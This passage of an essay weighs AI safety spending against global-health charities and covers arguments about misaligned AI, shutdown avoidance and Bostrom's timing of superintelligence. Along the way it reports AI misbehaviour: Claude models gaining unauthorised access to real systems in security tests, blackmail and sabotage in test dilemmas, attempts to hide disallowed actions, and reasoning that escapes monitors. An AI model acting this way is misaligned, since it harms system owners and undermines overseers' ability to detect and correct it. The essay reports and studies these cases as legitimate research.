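Thorstad doesn't think ordinary misalignment is enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but that agent was very simple, and language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

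Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent might choose between entering a room, where it can move among several states, and shutting down, a single state it can never leave. Across all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to these states, the highest reward falls in the room more often than on shutdown because the room has more states, so in this sense staying switched on is better for most goals.

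Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. If a clever agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

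Thorstad's deeper objection is that training doesn't assign goals at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and his upbringing helps explain that preference. An AI system that learned its values from reasonably good data might be no more likely than he is to have them reversed.

Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk this century, so he cautiously concludes that doubts about that risk weaken their case and may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive priorities.

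How much a lower chance of AI catastrophe strengthens the case for bednets depends on how many future lives are at stake. If $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes and 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, bednets do more good only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 4 million. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, but that doesn't show the chance is that low. If only 50 billion future lives are at stake, bednets do more good once the chance falls below 1 in 2,000. His criticism should therefore have the most effect on people who already doubt that humanity has a long future.

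Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. He also says the Pascal's mugging objection isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

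Price is right that refuting an argument for a danger doesn't make the danger negligible. But his answer to the mugging objection is too hasty. It addresses the chance of disaster, not the chance of preventing it, and it doesn't address Thorstad's question of whether the claimed probabilities are well supported.

Thorstad may also be demanding more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, but claim 4 requires only that some misaligned agents seek power. A few systems with unusual goals might be enough, as long as nobody, including other AI systems, could stop them.

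Recent events cast more doubt on the reassurance from GPT-4o. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these and a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

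The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and nothing they did resembled an attempt to seize world power, so the incidents don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But the models could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong, so a good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how a system will act when it has a task to finish.

### Evidence that alignment training works

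Whether more effort will improve alignment is partly an experimental question. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers worked with older Claude models that had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, where the model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

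The researchers then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though none of the conversations showed an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

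Training a model on cases similar to the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions attacks on real people and systems by Claude and other models, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Problems are also getting harder to spot. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing down its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning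 may miss what matters.

The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues describe methods that carried over unusually well, while Lindsey describes a broader experience of training. Both suggest that the choice of method matters a lot, which is some evidence that more effort pays off. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that alignment fails regardless of effort. The experiments measured failures that researchers already knew how to detect, and the most worrying failures may be ones that a more capable system can hide.

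AI can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

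Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, where a score shows whether a fix has worked. They contrast these with tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. An automated researcher could make mistakes in those tasks that nobody catches. If companies can fix the measurable problems cheaply, they will fix many of them without donors. A donor's money would then do more good on the tasks that are hard to supervise, where there is less evidence that anyone can make progress.

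### Whether $1 billion still averts 1% of catastrophes

The guess that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of AI catastrophes dates from 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill described the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small and Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year. Much more money is available now. Thorstad reports that a single non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, enough to cover Open Philanthropy's spending at that rate for at least 20 years. AI companies also pay for alignment research, but it is hard to say how much of this to count, because the same work often makes their products more useful.

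Extra money normally achieves less as a field grows. If each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good, as Greaves and Tarsney assume for existential risk in general, then the effect of a further donation is inversely proportional to the total. The table shows the good done by AI safety as a multiple of the good done by bednets, with the chance of catastrophe held at 0.1%.

| Growth in total spending since 2021 | Catastrophes averted per $1 billion | With 10¹⁴ future lives | With 50 billion future lives |
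|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4,000 | 2 |
| Tenfold | 0.1% | 400 | 0.2 |
| Hundredfold | 0.01% | 40 | 0.02 |

Spending would have to grow 4,000-fold before bednets were as cost-effective if there are 10¹⁴ future lives, but only twofold if there are 50 billion. Replacing the 0.1% risk with the researchers' 5% multiplies every figure in the last two columns by 50. A 50-fold growth in spending would cancel that increase, so it would be misleading to update the risk using new surveys but keep the 2021 estimate of what the money achieves.

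Returns may have fallen more slowly than this, because researchers can now experiment on systems that misbehave, and automated research may let each dollar buy more. But if companies solve more of the problem on their own, alignment will succeed without extra effort in some cases that used to need it, which leaves less for donors to achieve.

The 1% figure now looks too high for a general addition to alignment research, but it may still be fair for a neglected project that companies have no commercial reason to fund. Because the 1% was a guess, a donor would do better to estimate a particular project's effect than to adjust the old figure.

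### Lasting rule by whoever controls the AI

Successful alignment would prevent AI systems from pursuing their own aims, but a ruler could still use obedient systems to keep power. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. In the authoritarian future that Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI police force and army would make rebellion or a coup impossible, and the ruler's successor might be a digital copy of his brain.

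The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered the early stages of such a loss of freedom. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. A country can recover from authoritarian rule, so these forecasts don't measure the chance of permanent tyranny. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts also ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe harms over the next five years.

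Adding this danger to the earlier example changes some of the choices. Suppose that if alignment succeeds, there is a 2% chance that a ruler uses AI to take power permanently, and that this is as bad as extinction. Clara, who is 99% sure that alignment will succeed anyway, now faces about a 2% risk of permanent rule, twice her risk from misaligned AI. If $1 billion of work on laws and safeguards removed 1% of that risk, it would have a 2 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with 1 in 10,000 for alignment research, so she should fund the safeguards. Anna should still fund alignment research, because its chance of preventing a catastrophe in her case is still about 9 in 10,000.

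Slowing down could help here too by giving legislatures time to limit who may command powerful systems. But an agreement to halt development would need strong enforcement, and the governments that enforced it would gain a great deal of control over the technology.

How much this matters depends on what the ruler wants. If a lasting regime left most people reasonably well off, preventing it would do much less good than preventing extinction. But a cruel regime that spread to other stars could be far worse than extinction. If lasting rule were 50 times as bad as extinction, a 2% chance of it would cancel the whole benefit of successful alignment.

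## Whether concern for people alive today is enough

An AI catastrophe in the next few decades could kill about eight billion people alive today. Preventing it might matter a great deal even to someone who gives no weight to the far future. If so, the case for work on AI risk does not depend on longtermism or on the enormous future populations that lead critics to make the comparison with Pascal's mugging.

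### The case without longtermism

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that people could be warned about unaligned AI without controversial philosophy. Effective altruists often introduced the danger by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, which he thought was unnecessary. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If you are under about 50, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

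He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for the people alive at the time, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. He added that nobody has a certain way to rescue a billion people.

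Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, made a similar case from his own experience. He worked full-time on AI safety, though he doubted total utilitarianism, had some sympathy for person-affecting views and didn't really consider himself a longtermist. These views made little difference to what he did. He thought that at least a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction in his lifetime, or at least a 0.1% chance of biological threats doing so, gave people enough reason to work on these risks. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%.

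### Counting eight billion lives

A high risk isn't enough, because the work also has to lower it, and Nanda doesn't estimate by how much it would. The formula used earlier supplies that step if *N* is set at 8 billion, the number of people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, where *p* is 0.1% and *f* is 1%:

0.001 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,000,000,000 = 0.008 lives saved per $100

That is about a third of the 0.025 lives that bednets save. AI safety matches bednets when *p* is about 0.3%. At 5%, the median answer from AI researchers, it saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. At Nanda's 1%, it saves 3.2 times as many. His 0.1% for biological risks is too low for work on them to match bednets, even if $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, though the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

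In a calculation of this kind, Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through the best health charities. He thought the same money could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply a reduction of only about 0.3 in a million. Using the researchers' 5% raises this to 15 in a million, which supports Alexander's view.

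This version of the argument is much harder to turn into a mugging because the payoff can't exceed the number of people alive today. For $1 billion to do more good here than if spent on bednets, it must have at least a 1 in 32,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who ignores small probabilities may still object to an individual's donation, since at that break-even point $100 has only a 1 in 320 billion chance of preventing it.

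The fixed payoff also makes the AI estimates far more important. When 10¹⁴ lives were at stake, the chance of transformative AI arriving could fall to 1 in 40,000 before bednets did more good. The table shows how high that chance has to be if only people alive today count.

| Chance of catastrophe given arrival | If $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes | If it averts 0.1% | If it averts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
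| 1% | 31% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 6% | 63% | Impossible |
| 20% | 1.6% | 16% | Impossible |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6% | 63% |

"Impossible" means that bednets do more good even if transformative AI is certain to arrive. The second column of percentages is especially important because a tenfold increase in spending since 2021 could have cut *f* to 0.1%. In that case, someone who thinks transformative AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives would need to be fairly confident that it will arrive to have reason to pass up bednets. For someone who puts that chance at 1%, bednets do more good whatever they think about timelines.

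The forecaster Eli Lifland tested Alexander's and Nanda's claim with his own inputs in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He assumed that AI poses a 10% existential risk and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of that risk. On those assumptions, saving the life of someone alive today costs $375, compared with $4,500 through the charities GiveWell recommends. He estimated that animal welfare work costs $450 for the equivalent of saving one human life, though he called that figure especially rough.

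Lifland didn't treat AI safety's lead as decisive, since his estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. A commenter objected that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk probably does far more good than later donations, whose returns might be 10 to 100 times lower. If returns are 10 times lower, AI safety costs $3,750 per life, almost the same as the health charities, and if they are 100 times lower, it costs $37,500. Lifland found the objection plausible but not obvious, because a field as young as AI safety may never have had any easy gains.

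In his reply, Alexander admitted that his view rested on an intuition that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that people who hold this view should say so when they ask others to work on the problem. This seems right, because an argument about "you and everyone you know" is misleading if the person making it would switch to bednets if they didn't give extinction extra weight.

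A donor doesn't have to count an astronomical number of future people for AI safety to match bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, the two do equal good per dollar if 25 billion lives are at stake. A donor who counts all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today would therefore have to count only another 17 billion. At 10 billion births per century, those people will all be born within about 170 years.

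### When the catastrophe comes

Counting lives makes AI safety look somewhat better than counting years of life does. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated that if everyone died tomorrow, the average person would lose 32.5 years. A bednet usually protects a small child, who might live another 60 if saved. With those figures and a 5% risk, $100 spent on AI safety saves 13 years of life and $100 spent on bednets saves 1.5. AI safety still does nearly 9 times as well, compared with 16 times when counting lives, and the break-even risk rises from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

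The advantage shrinks further if the catastrophe comes later, as another commenter on Lifland's post pointed out, because people alive today will be older and many will have died. A catastrophe in 20 years might take half as many years of life from them as one tomorrow would. By 2100 even today's babies will be 74. The date matters much less to longtermists, because extinction would eliminate almost the whole future whether it came in 2030 or 2100.

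A person-affecting view can also count everyone who will be alive when the catastrophe happens, probably around ten billion people, because being killed in 2080 would harm someone born in 2050. A later date for the catastrophe then weakens the argument much less.

### What governments should spend

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more public spending to prevent global catastrophes, defined as those that kill at least five billion people. Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%. Spread evenly, this is about 1.85% per decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe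 in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

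1. At least five-ninths of the population would die in a catastrophe, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. US agencies already put a money value on reducing the risk of death. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and shrinks by 7% for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

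About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. He adds that during the Covid pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

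These are strong arguments for government spending, but they don't show that a donor should choose AI safety over bednets. Lifland makes this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. If $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even with the better estimate of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, about four times the $4,000 it costs to save a child with bednets. A government that will pay $7 million to save one citizen should accept either price, but a donor who can save people anywhere in the world should buy bednets instead.

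The measures behind this average also differ widely. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. This part of the argument doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence or any unprecedented disaster.

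### Where the two arguments part

In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill agreed that catastrophic risks would deserve far more attention even if people cared only about the next 20 years. But he called any agreement between longtermists and neartermists about what to do "very fragile", since it could end as more money came in or the evidence changed. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might leave, while longtermists would look for the next-best way to help future generations.

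Money is the simplest example. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is 5%. A donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today should stop funding AI safety once another $1 billion would avert fewer than 1 in 1,600 of these catastrophes. A donor who also counts future people, for a total of 10¹⁴ lives, should continue until it would avert fewer than 1 in 20 million. The two donors agree while the field is small and its best projects lack money, but they disagree over the wide range between these two thresholds.

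Shulman and Thornley regard the longtermist's higher limit on spending as a political problem. They say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify heavy taxes and cuts to medical care or pensions for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that voters would reject this. They also think a longtermist policy would achieve little more than their own, since the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each extra measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. This is plausible for a world that spends very little, but someone who expects 10²⁴ future lives would still consider the small later reductions worth buying.

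The two arguments also favour different projects. For people alive today, a disaster that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99%. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation therefore do little for people alive today, although they might save the whole future. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, is a higher priority for people concerned with the present than for longtermists. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century, but only a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

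One of MacAskill's examples was a future in which developers solve alignment and someone uses AI to make bad values permanent. He thought that a large share of the future's expected value could be lost this way. An argument that counts only people alive today leaves out most of that loss. A dictatorship that lasts a million years is no worse for the people alive at its start than one that lasts for the rest of their lives, and if it treats them well, they may lose nothing.

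### How much risk to accept for faster progress

MacAskill also warned that people who care only about the present might become accelerationists. They might decide that aligned AI could give them extremely long and happy lives, and that the risk of misalignment was small by comparison. Four years later, Bostrom worked out this reasoning in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work did much to establish longtermism, but here he deliberately counts only people who already exist.

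He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

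(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The comparison changes if people can wait for AI to become safer. Some of them will die of other causes during the wait, so Bostrom looks for the point at which further gains in safety no longer make up for those deaths. The table applies his basic formula, which leaves out discounting and improvements in quality of life.

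| Risk if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Slow progress in reducing the risk often favours an early launch because waiting adds so little safety. Very fast progress favours a short wait because researchers soon remove most of the risk. Long delays make sense when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

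A longtermist would wait much longer than someone concerned only with people alive today. On the figures given earlier, a ten-year delay is worth it for the long-run future if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a ten-year delay that eliminated the risk would be worth it only if the risk had been above about 21%.

Part of that gap arises because Bostrom simplifies by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At the real rate, about 8% of people, not 22%, would die during a ten-year wait, and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, still ten times the longtermist's.

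Bostrom argues that people who discount the future, or who dislike risking the years they already have, should usually wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In his models, the best policy is therefore often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

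Longtermism doesn't always favour caution. A commenter on Alexander's post points out that someone who simply adds up welfare might prefer a 1% chance of a glorious future among the stars, with extinction otherwise, to humanity's certain survival on Earth for five billion years. But the commenter also imagines an AI with a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone, a risk that a century of work would reduce to one in a quadrillion. In that case, the longtermist would wait for the work to be done, while the short-termist would switch the AI on now.

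### What people alive today want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) accuses Bostrom of recklessness. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then disown the argument when challenged. He is particularly disturbed that launching immediately is sometimes the best option in the models at a 95% risk of disaster. In the basic model, that happens only if safety work cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, which would make waiting almost useless. "Full speed ahead" is also an unfair description of advice to pause before deployment.

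Häggström's other objections are harder to answer. Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, but many people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström suspects the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more noticeable, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

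Surveys weakly support Häggström's point about preferences. Shulman and Thornley cite one in which only 23% of people at first judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told them to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. Many people seem to care about humanity's future once they think about it, but it is unclear how much they would give up for it.

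Shulman and Thornley would let governments measure how much citizens value protecting future generations by what they are willing to pay for it. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which do little for anyone now alive. People who reject longtermism as a moral theory could still support that spending, because it would fund something that people alive today want.
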